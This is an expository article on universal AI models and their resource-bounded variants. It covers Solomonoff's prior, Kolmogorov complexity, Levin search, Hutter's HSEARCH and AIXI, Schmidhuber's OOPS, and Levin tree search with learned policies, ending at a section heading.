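# Universal models of artificial intelligence by Hutter and Schmidhuber, and how they have been given resource limits

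## The problem these models address and the terms they use

A universal model of artificial intelligence is a mathematical design for one machine that is meant to do well on every computable problem, rather than on a single task such as chess or translation. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls his design, AIXI, universal because it can interact with any computable environment, whether deterministic or random. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) points out that the theory assumes infinite computing resources. This assumption simplifies the definitions and proofs, but it also means that nobody can run the models as they stand.

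For these designs, Schmidhuber (2003) assumes in *The New AI* that the environment's responses follow a computable probability distribution. He argues that nobody could formally specify the environment otherwise. Most earlier work assumed far more, for instance that the best next action depends only on the current input.

The history starts with Solomonoff (1964), who proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* giving a sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his publications apparently received little attention until the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who had reached similar conclusions independently, began to refer to them in 1968. In 1973 Leonid Levin published universal search, which solves problems by running all programs in parallel. Marcus Hutter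 combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory and in 2000 presented AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, introduced the speed prior, which lowers the probability of data that take long to compute. In 2003 he introduced the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

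### Programs as explanations

Legg illustrates the problem with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people continue it with 9 because they take it for the odd numbers, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same four numbers and then 33. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so a machine that has to predict the next number needs another reason to prefer the first. Legg draws on Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that agrees with the observations, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. A universal model keeps all the hypotheses and gives the simpler ones more weight, so it needs an exact measure of simplicity.

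These models measure simplicity by program length. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run the programs of all the others. An ordinary computer would be universal if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The theorist chooses one universal machine in advance, called the reference machine, and measures the length in bits of every program on it. If the reference machine takes programs in the language C, the program `main(){while(1)printf("1");}`, which prints 1s forever, has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits a character. Legg estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long.

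The programs must also be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can detect the last bit of a program without any marker after it. This works when no program is the opening part of another, and mathematicians call such a set prefix-free. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates it with the four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A machine reading the stream 0111010110 from the left can divide it in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110. Any string can be made self-delimiting by putting as many zeros in front of it as it has bits, followed by a 1, so that 101 becomes 0001101. This adds n + 1 bits to a string of n bits. A better code, which states the length in binary, adds only about twice the logarithm of n.

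The programs must be prefix-free so that their weights can serve as probabilities. A program of length l gets the weight 2^-l, which is the chance that l tosses of a fair coin spell it out. If every string counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity, because the strings of each length would together weigh 1. The two strings of one bit would weigh 1/2 each, the four strings of two bits 1/4 each, and so on. For prefix-free programs the total is at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. Bédard's proof gives each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 0 gets the numbers from 0 up to 1/2, the program 10 gets those from 1/2 up to 3/4, and 110 and 111 get an eighth each. A program of length l gets an interval of length 2^-l. Two intervals could overlap only if one program were the beginning of the other, so the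 intervals of prefix-free programs don't overlap and their total length is at most 1.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine and then stops. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits, are enough to print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain nearly the whole record.

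K is incomputable, meaning that no program can produce K(x) for every x. Running all the candidate programs gives an upper bound on K(x) that improves as more of them finish. This doesn't always establish the exact value, because some programs never stop, and no general test can distinguish these from slow programs that will eventually print x. Legg notes that in practice researchers use file compressors to estimate K(x).

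All these lengths depend on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the values of K(x) on U and V differ by at most c bits. Because V is universal, it can run an interpreter for U's programs. Adding that interpreter to the front of U's shortest program for x gives a program that prints x on V. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who found it independently between 1964 and 1966.

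Kolmogorov expected c to be hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, for "reasonable" machines, but the theorem does not define "reasonable". A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a file of several million bits, but it is too large for a useful measurement of a fifty-bit string. One can also construct a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints a long, intricate string of one's choice. The later discussion of whether universal models favour any environment covers how such a perverse choice of machine affects AIXI.

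### The universal prior at work

Solomonoff's universal prior turns program lengths into predictions. It gives a string x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^-l(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where l(p) is the length of p. Equivalently, M(x) is the chance that the reference machine, fed with coin tosses, prints something that starts with x. Short programs dominate the sum. For the close relative m(x), which counts only programs that print exactly x and stop, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard result that m(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to constant factors.

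A toy machine with only four programs shows how the prior learns. (It is far from universal, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Program | Weight | Output | Share after "11" | Share after "111" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 11111111… | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 10101010… | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 11011011… | 1/6 | 0 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 11110000… | 1/6 | 1/5 |

Once the machine has read 11, the second program is ruled out, and the remaining weights of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 are scaled up to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 so that they add up to 1. The first and fourth programs continue with a 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. If the next bit were a 0 instead, only the third program would survive, and every later prediction would be certain.

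When chance is involved, each hypothesis assigns a probability to the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. Legg's example is a coin that is two-headed, two-tailed or fair, with a prior of 1/3 for each. Four heads in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis, 0 under the second and 1/16 under the third. The weight of the two-headed hypothesis rises to 16/17, that of the fair coin falls to 1/17, and the probability of a fifth head is 33/34. If the prior instead halves with each extra bit of program length, one observed head offsets one extra bit, because it doubles the odds of two-headed against fair. If the two-headed hypothesis needs three bits more than the fair one, those odds start at 1 to 8, and four heads raise them to only 2 to 1.

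In 1978 Solomonoff proved a general bound on the error of this method. Suppose that the data follow some computable distribution μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that specifies μ. The expected squared error in the predicted probability of the next bit, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most K(μ) times half the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.35 K(μ). For a μ that takes 1,000 bits to specify, the sum stays below 347. Legg's presentation of the proof uses a second form of the prior, a weighted average of all the hypotheses, which agrees with M up to a constant factor. The true μ is one of these hypotheses and has weight 2^-K(μ), so the average gives any data at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives them. However, the theorem does not limit when the errors occur, and M, like K, is incomputable. One can only approximate M from below, by running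 more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x.

### Acting for reward

Solomonoff's predictor forecasts a sequence without affecting it, whereas an agent also acts. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment, which the theory models as a program or a probability distribution. The environment returns an observation and a reward, which in Legg's version is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule that maps the history so far to the next action. In Legg's two-coins game, the action is a guess at the number of heads, the observation is how the coins fall, and a right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while each other guess is right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, the best guess is two heads, which is right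 64 per cent of the time. An agent that does not know the bias has to learn it from the history. In chess, the agent also has to plan, because its moves change what it will observe next.

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that earns 0.1 per cycle while it explores for 90 cycles, and 1 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent has earned 50 and the second 19, but after 1,000 cycles the totals are 500 and 919. The designer therefore has to choose either a horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count, or a discount, which gives later rewards less weight. If each reward's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous one's, the second agent does better when that fraction exceeds about 0.991. Hutter's AIXI chooses its actions in this loop to maximize the reward it expects under the universal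 prior.

### Limits on time and memory, and what constants hide

A time limit caps the number of elementary steps that a machine may execute, and a space limit caps the number of memory cells that it may use. A time limit also restricts memory, since reaching a new cell takes at least one step. A space limit does little to restrict running time. A counter with 100 bits of memory runs through 2^100 values before it repeats, which takes about 40 trillion years at a billion values a second. Program length is a separate quantity, because a short program may run for a long time and use a lot of memory.

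A time limit makes much that was incomputable computable. One can find the shortest program that prints x within t steps by running programs from shortest to longest, each for up to t steps, until one prints x. This search can still require an impractical amount of computation, since there are 2^100, or about 10^30, bit strings of length 100 alone.

Many theorems about these models hold only "up to a constant". Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, gives the usual definition for running times and similar quantities, under which f(n) = O(g(n)) if there are positive constants c and n0 such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n above n0. Both c and n0 can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one method needs n^3 steps on an input of size n and another needs 2^1000 times n. The second is better by this standard because its number of steps grows more slowly with n. But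 it takes fewer steps than the first only when n exceeds 2^500, about 3 × 10^150, and no input will ever be that large.

Constants in program length are riskier to ignore, because lengths appear in the exponent. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes, an additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative one in the prior. Two reference machines can differ by 300 bits, well within what Kolmogorov thought reasonable, and this can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Levin's universal search halves a program's share of the computing time with every extra bit, so 300 more bits multiply the running time by the same factor.

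## Levin's universal search and its extensions by Hutter and Schmidhuber

Levin's universal search, or Levin search, runs all programs in parallel and spends a fraction 2^-l(p) of its steps on each program p, where l(p) is the length of p. These fractions add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. The universal prior uses the same weights as probabilities.

Levin search applies to problems whose answers are quick to check. The user supplies a fast function g and a target x, and the search looks for a y such that g(y) = x. In factoring, x is a large number, y is a pair of whole numbers greater than 1, and g multiplies them. No published method factors very long numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, but multiplying two candidates is fast. The search depends on this check because an arbitrary program can output anything, as Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for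 All Well-Defined Problems*.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract and was more interested in Levin's remark that one can translate every search problem into a tiling problem. Levin submitted both results in 1972, when he was in trouble with the communist authorities and friends advised him to publish while he still could.

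### How long Levin search takes

Suppose program p finds a solution, and running p and verifying its answer takes t steps. Since p receives a fraction 2^-l(p) of the time, the search finishes after at most 2^l(p) · t steps, even if nobody knows p in advance. The factor 2^l(p) doesn't depend on the input x, so Levin search is asymptotically optimal for problems of this kind.

If p is 10 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, including the check, the bound is 2^10 · 1,000, or about a million steps, which a computer that executes a billion steps a second can run in a millisecond. If p takes the same 1,000 steps but is 100 bits long, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary program text, the bound is about 10^33 steps, and the same computer would need about 40,000 trillion years.

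An actual computer can't run infinitely many programs at once. Hutter describes a variant called SEARCH, from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. In phase 20, a 19-bit program gets 2 steps and a 10-bit program gets 1,024, so the 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds. Each phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so all 20 phases take fewer than 2^21 steps in total, or about 2.1 million.

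The earlier phases together take less time than the last one, because each phase is twice as long as the one before. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Solomonoff, that the total time stays below 2 · 2^l(p) · t. The proof assumes that p finishes exactly when its share of the last phase runs out. If p needs slightly more time than its share of one phase and has to wait for the next, the factor of 2 can rise to nearly 4.

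Li and Vitányi also describe a simpler schedule, SIMPLE, which numbers the programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. They suggest that it scales worse than SEARCH for programs far down the list. Hutter disagrees because SEARCH is itself on the list, so SIMPLE eventually runs it and is slower than SEARCH only by a constant factor. He still recommends SEARCH in practice because this constant is rather large.

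The idea is more useful when the list of candidates is short. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, gives the example of a designer who can't decide between depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, and breadth-first search, which explores all branches level by level. Breadth-first search is often better, but it may fill the fast memory and then slow down by a factor of 10,000 or more. Running both methods with half the time each takes at most twice as long as running only the better one, plus a little overhead.

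### Levin's complexity Kt

Levin search treats one extra bit of program length and a doubling of running time as equally costly. Levin's complexity Kt measures both together. For an answer y to a problem x,

Kt(y|x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log T over all programs p that produce y from x,

where T is the number of steps for producing and checking y, and the logarithm has base 2. A 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps gives a value of about 20, and a 100-bit program that takes 1,000 steps gives about 110. Levin search examines candidate answers in order of Kt, and it needs about 2^k steps to cover all those with a value up to k.

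Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once some program has produced y with a total of k, a better program can have at most k bits and run for at most 2^k steps, so only finitely many trials remain. (The speed prior, covered in a later section, makes a similar trade between length and time.) Levin also values Kt because it applies to single problems, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's theorem, whereas the usual theory of computational difficulty covers only families of problems.

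Levin does not accept that the constant factors in optimal search must be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they can prove theorems, so he suspects that they contain an efficient and nearly universal method of guessing. Such a method would need an underlying machine that wastes almost no bits, since every extra bit in a program doubles the search time. Levin admits that his view is only a feeling, and he asks, as an open question, whether every algorithm for a sufficiently general search problem can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs.

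### HSEARCH: proofs about programs instead of checks of answers

For many problems, nobody knows a quick way to check an answer. Anyone can check values that satisfy a logical formula by inserting them, but there is no known quick way to check that no such values exist. Multiplying two large square matrices (tables of numbers) is another example. Hutter knew of no way to verify the product in fewer steps than the fast multiplication method he cites takes to compute it. Levin search would have to repeat this slow check for many wrong candidates.

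His algorithm, HSEARCH, looks for proofs about programs instead. The user supplies a program p* or another formal specification of the function to compute, and HSEARCH looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

- Part A gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all the proofs in a formal axiom system, from short to long. If a proof establishes that some program p computes the same function as p*, and that p never takes longer than a time limit t_p, part A adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
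- Part B also gets 10 per cent. For each pair on the list it calculates t_p(x), the limit for the actual input x. Some limits are slow to calculate, so part B uses Levin search and gives each pair a share of 2^-(l(p) + l(t_p)). It records the program with the lowest limit so far.
- Part C gets 80 per cent. It runs the recorded program for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and before each round it switches to the new record holder if there is one. As soon as a program finishes, part C prints the result and stops all three parts.

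At the start, the recorded program is p* itself. Hutter proves that HSEARCH finishes on input x within

5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p

steps, for every program p that has a proof of the required kind. Here time_tp(x) is the time for calculating the limit t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that depend on p but not on x.

The factor 5 comes from part C. Once part B has recorded a limit of t steps, part C succeeds no later than the first round longer than t steps. This round has at most 2t steps, and all rounds up to and including it together take fewer than 4t. Part C gets 80 per cent of the time, so the total is at most 4t / 0.8 = 5t. Giving part C more of the time could lower the factor to just above 4, and Schmidhuber later reported, from personal communication with Hutter, that it can be brought as close to 1 as desired.

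The constant c_p accounts for the time needed to find the proof. If the proof is L bits long, there are fewer than 2^(L+1) proofs of that length or less, and checking one takes on the order of L^2 steps. Allowing for part A's 10 per cent share and for the delay in part C, Hutter gets c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L^2). The other constant, d_p, is 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)). The exponential factor multiplies the solution's running time in Levin search, but in HSEARCH it multiplies only the time for calculating a limit, which is often negligible. The proof search adds a fixed amount of time, regardless of the input.

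Hutter illustrates this with matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes fewer than 2n^3 steps, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes c · n^2.81 steps for some constant c. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes d · n^2 log n steps for some constant d. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, HSEARCH takes at most about 5d · n^2 log n steps for large matrices, even if its programmer doesn't know the method.

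### Blum's speed-up theorem

HSEARCH's guarantee is compatible with a theorem by Manuel Blum that seems to exclude it. The theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them there is another that is much faster on large inputs. HSEARCH's bound refers only to programs with proofs that they are correct and keep to a time limit. For one of Blum's functions, some programs are much faster than HSEARCH, but the axiom system can't prove that any of them is correct and keeps to a suitably low time limit that is quick to calculate.

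The axiom system can't prove HSEARCH correct, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. HSEARCH runs whatever programs the system certifies, so a proof within the system that HSEARCH is always right would also prove the system consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. A proof from outside the system can still establish that HSEARCH is correct.

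Hutter also concludes that, under the proof requirement, a single program is both among the shortest for a function and, up to the constants, among the fastest. To construct it, one inserts the shortest program that provably computes the function into HSEARCH as p*. The result is only a constant number of bits longer than that program, and it satisfies the same time bound. This is surprising because Blum's ever faster programs also get longer and longer, which might suggest that speed requires long programs.

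### What the constant c_p means for use

If a proof is 1,000 bits long and the constant hidden in O(L^2) is 1, c_p is 40 · 2^1001 · 1,000^2, or about 10^309 steps. Schmidhuber cites an estimate that physics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 10^51 operations per second, so such a computer would need about 10^258 seconds. A length of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters, which is very little for a formal proof that a useful program is correct and fast.

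On any input that p* can handle in a reasonable time, part C will therefore finish running p* long before part A finds a useful alternative. HSEARCH then produces the same answer as p*, up to five times more slowly. If p* can't handle the input in a reasonable time, HSEARCH can't either, unless there is a better program with an extremely short proof.

Hutter acknowledges this and describes his paper as another warning about the O() notation. He suggests keeping the results of part A, which don't depend on x, so that a user who evaluates the same function many times incurs c_p only once. He also suggests replacing the enumeration of all proofs with a capable theorem prover. More speculatively, special proof formats that allow much faster checking might reduce the constants to their logarithms.

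Chedid proposes a variant of HSEARCH whose bound has no additive constant, but his proof assumes that the search stops within t_p(x) steps, which nothing guarantees. His algorithm also has to find the right proof first, and it gives a proof of L bits only a fraction 2^-L of the computation time.

### OOPS: reusing earlier solutions

Neither Levin search nor HSEARCH learns anything from one problem that helps with the next. This is a serious omission, since reusing an earlier solution to make the next program 20 bits shorter would make Levin search about a million times faster. Chedid recalls that Solomonoff proposed in 1985 to write new programs largely as references to old ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues instead raised the probability of each program that Levin search found as a solution, using a fixed learning rate. But this lowers the probabilities of all other programs,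 one of which may solve the next problem.

Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, OOPS, to avoid this risk. He judges it by a standard he calls bias-optimality. The searcher starts with a probability distribution P over programs, which represents its bias. P may be the universal prior or come from the grammar of a programming language. If a program p solves the problem in time t, including the time to test the solution, a bias-optimal searcher needs at most t / P(p) in total. An n-bias-optimal searcher needs at most n times as long. For a program with probability 1/1,000 that takes one second, the limits are 1,000 seconds and 1,000n seconds. The standard concerns only how a searcher divides its time given P, so a bias-optimal search will still take impractically long if P assigns a tiny probability to every useful program.

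OOPS builds each program one instruction at a time and runs the program while building it. When execution reaches the end of the code written so far, OOPS adds another instruction and continues. If a program solves the current task, OOPS freezes it, storing it where later programs can call or copy it but can't change it.

For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recently frozen program and half on entirely new programs. It needs to test the extensions only on the new task, because on all earlier tasks the frozen program finishes without reaching the end of its code, so the added instructions have no effect. If the user wants one program for all the tasks, an entirely new program has to solve every task so far.

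Schmidhuber shows that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, apart from hardware overheads. Three things each slow the search by a factor of 2: dividing the time between old and new programs, repeating the search with ever larger time limits, as in Levin search, and restoring the memory after each failed program. On ordinary computers, he expects the total slowdown to stay below about 100.

The beginning of a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow. OOPS then searches for the rest of the program under the changed probabilities. Schmidhuber calls this metasearching, since OOPS is in effect searching for a better search method. The extra instructions make the program longer, which lowers its probability, so metasearching helps only if they raise the probability of the remaining code enough to outweigh this reduction.

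### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Schmidhuber reports that earlier learning systems had managed at most five disks, and that planning programs tended to fail beyond 15. But a short program can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. It calls itself to move all the disks except the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then calls itself again to move the others on top of it.

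Without earlier training, OOPS got no further than Hanoi puzzles with three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore trained it first on an easier task that also has a recursive solution. Given a number n, the program had to write n 1s followed by n 2s. OOPS worked through this task for n from 1 to 30 and then through Hanoi puzzles with 1 to 30 disks.

| Task | Total steps so far | What OOPS had found |
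|---|---|---|
| One 1, one 2 | under 0.5 million | Code for this case only |
| Up to five of each | 3 billion | A long, clumsy extension of the first code |
| Up to six of each | 31 billion (0.3 days) | A short recursive program that works for every n |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 31 billion (under 1 ms later) | A single move |
| Hanoi, 2 disks | 260 billion | A new program for 1 and 2 disks only |
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 541 billion | A recursive program for any number of disks |
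| Hanoi, 30 disks | 679 billion (4 days in all) | The same recursive program |

The final Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of all the instructions that occur in the frozen program for the 1s and 2s. These include the instructions for defining a function and making it call itself, which the remaining seven use to solve the puzzle. Under the starting probabilities, the whole program has a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11. Without the first three instructions, the remaining seven have a probability of only 4.5 × 10^-14. The ratio is about 2,000. From these probabilities, Schmidhuber calculated a speed-up by a factor of roughly 1,000, from several years to a few days, but he did not run the slower search to measure it.

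The result depended on a good deal of prior knowledge. OOPS started with 73 instructions, five of them specific to the two tasks. For Hanoi, one instruction moved a disk between two designated pegs and two others exchanged the roles of the pegs, which are exactly the operations the recursive solution needs. The input contained the number of disks and a symbol for each peg. Before each series of tasks, Schmidhuber also raised the probabilities of the instructions that gave access to the relevant operations.

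Schmidhuber acknowledges all this and estimates how much more prior knowledge could have helped. If he had allowed only the seven instructions that solve the puzzle, their probability would have been 1.2 × 10^-6, about 13,000 times that of the program OOPS found. OOPS could then have solved the puzzle with 10 disks in under an hour without any training. In this case, a good choice of instructions would have helped more than the training did.

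The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence that it would work on tasks whose solutions the designer doesn't already know. Even within the training series, the earlier solutions for the 1s and 2s did not help find the recursive program. OOPS also does not invent easier tasks for itself, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone. The jump from one task to the next also has to stay small. He estimates that OOPS running on a computer as massive as the sun might take one minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but would not find a 300-bit one for centuries.

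### Why these methods don't directly suit an agent that seeks reward

There is no quick way to check which policy earns an agent the most reward over its lifetime. Measuring a policy's reward may require following it for the agent's whole life, leaving no time to try another. Levin search would have to count the duration of such a test toward each candidate policy's time limit.

HSEARCH needs a formal specification of the function to compute, though it doesn't need to test answers. An agent that doesn't know its environment can't specify which action is best, and Hutter says that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. OOPS has to undo the effects of each failed program before it tries the next one. This is easy in a simulation, but with a physical robot it may be impossible to restore the earlier situation exactly.

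Schmidhuber adds that the policy that was best in the past isn't always best in the future. In his example, an agent may open one of two boxes in each round n. The left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n. The left box is better for the first nine rounds, but in round ten it contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024. A search for the policy that did best so far would choose the left box again, while a good agent would recognize the pattern and switch.

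Schmidhuber nevertheless sketches a way to use OOPS to maximize reward. One copy of OOPS searches for programs that predict what the environment will do, and another searches for actions that earn a high reward according to the best prediction so far. He doesn't claim that this is the best use of limited time. Hutter's AIXI addresses reward maximization directly. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can use a variant of OOPS to search for proofs.

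### Levin tree search with learned policies

Researchers now use Levin's trade-off mainly to search through sequences of actions instead of programs. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced Levin tree search for puzzles with a known starting position and predictable moves. The possible sequences of moves form a tree, in which each node is the position after one particular sequence. A policy, typically a trained neural network, assigns a probability to each move. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives the probability π(n) of a node n. At every step the algorithm expands the node with the lowest cost

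(d(n) + 1) / π(n),

where d(n) is the number of moves that lead to n, and expanding a node means generating the positions one move further on. The probability replaces the weight 2^-l(p) of a program, and the depth replaces its running time.

The cost has to include the depth. Suppose one first move leads into an endless corridor with no further choices, so every node in the corridor has the same probability, say 1/2. A search that always expanded the most probable node would follow the corridor forever and never reach a solution of probability 1/4 on another branch. When depth is included, the cost rises along the corridor until the other branch has a lower cost.

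Orseau and colleagues prove that the search finds a solution after at most n / p expansions, where n is the number of nodes on the path to any solution, including the root, and p is the probability the policy gives that path. If a solution is 20 moves deep and the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound is 21 / 0.9^20, or about 173 expansions. If the policy guesses uniformly among four moves, the bound is 21 · 4^20, or about 23 trillion. Much as in Levin search, the guarantee holds for any policy but is useful only if the policy is good.

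They tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck. It was competitive with a leading planning program. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) later replaced the neural network with context models, which come from data compression. Training these models on a given set of solutions is guaranteed to converge to the best parameters. The resulting policy solved Rubik's cube in only a few hundred expansions.

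Long solutions are still slow to find, because a solution's probability shrinks with every move. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) addresses this by starting a new Levin tree search at every node of the tree. A function called a rerooter assigns a weight to each node, and the searches share the time in proportion to these weights. If a solution has 20 moves, each with a probability of 1/2, plain Levin tree search needs at most about 22 million expansions. An ideal rerooter would give weight only to the start and to the position after ten correct moves. Each search would then need to find only ten moves, and the bound would fall to about 4,100 expansions.

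In practice nobody knows the right halfway position in advance. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) lets the program obtain the weights itself. One version gives more weight to nodes that a neural network estimates to be close to the goal. A second version groups connected positions into clusters and favours nodes in clusters that the search has hardly explored. A hybrid adds the two weights. All versions start with untrained networks, attempt the puzzles with a small budget and learn from those they solve. Weighted A*, an established method that uses estimated distances and no policy, is included for comparison. The average number of expansions on test puzzles was as follows.

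| Puzzle | Plain Levin tree search | Hybrid rerooter | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds, unlock an exit) | 195,451 (solved 10 of 100) | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (make objects from raw materials) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 180,381 |

Except where noted, the methods solved all the test puzzles. The rerooter makes a very large difference in BoulderDash and CraftWorld, but hardly any in Sokoban, where weighted A* does better than both versions of Levin tree search. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban positions don't form clear clusters. They also note that methods which didn't complete their training did much worse in the tests, because their networks had learned little. The largest differences may therefore be due more to how much the networks learned than to how well the methods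 search with a good policy.

A language model can also serve as the policy, since it assigns a probability to every continuation of a text. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, treat each step of a model's written reasoning as a move. They compare Levin tree search with a depth-first search that follows the most promising step and backtracks only when it gets stuck. On most tasks, this depth-first search must query the model a second time to rate each step, whereas Levin tree search uses the probabilities the model has already computed.

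The budgets were small but large enough for depth-first search to produce an answer every time. With Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, Levin tree search answered 70.4 per cent of logic problems correctly, compared with 49.0 per cent for depth-first search. In Blocksworld, where the model has to plan how to restack blocks, Levin tree search solved 28.6 per cent of the four-step problems, compared with 19.0 per cent for depth-first search. Both methods reached 47 per cent on sorting five numbers. The models were small and often weak at these tasks, so the results don't show how much a far stronger model would gain.

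The guarantee is also weaker here than for a puzzle. A puzzle program can check whether it has found a solution, but the search in these experiments stopped at the first complete answer, whether or not it was correct. Pendurkar and Sharon's bound therefore limits only the number of reasoning steps before the model gives an answer.

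## AIXI: Hutter's agent with unlimited computing

AIXI is a formula that gives an agent's next action based on everything it has done and perceived so far. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, started from decision theory, which determines the best action when the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, as in backgammon. For environments whose probabilities are unknown, he substituted a version of Solomonoff's universal prior that takes actions into account. He writes this prior as the Greek letter ξ (xi), which gives the agent its name.

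Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing alone would not solve AI. It would allow a program to play perfect chess by searching every continuation of the game, but it would not be enough for driving a car, because nobody has defined that problem precisely. Hutter suggests AIXI as a definition of the whole AI problem.

### The action formula

In each cycle i the agent sends an action a_i and receives a percept e_i, which consists of an observation and a reward r_i. In cycle k, with horizon m, AIXI takes the action

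a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m),

where ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = the sum of 2^-l(q) over all programs q that answer the actions a_1…a_m with the percepts e_1…e_m.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with ξ. Each program q is a candidate environment that reads the actions one at a time and outputs a percept after each. The first k − 1 cycles have already happened, so the sum includes only programs that would have produced the percepts actually received in response to the past actions, each weighted by 2^-l(q). These weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

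The factor (r_k + … + r_m) is the total reward in one possible future. Multiplying it by ξ gives that future's contribution to the expected reward. The formula then works backwards from the last cycle, m. The sum over e_m adds up the contributions of all the percepts that could follow the last action, and the maximum over a_m selects the action with the largest sum. The same two steps are repeated for each earlier cycle, back to cycle k. This procedure is called expectimax. It resembles the search in a chess program, except that it averages over the possible replies instead of assuming the worst one. After the real percept arrives, AIXI repeats the whole calculation for the next cycle.

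### An example with two environments

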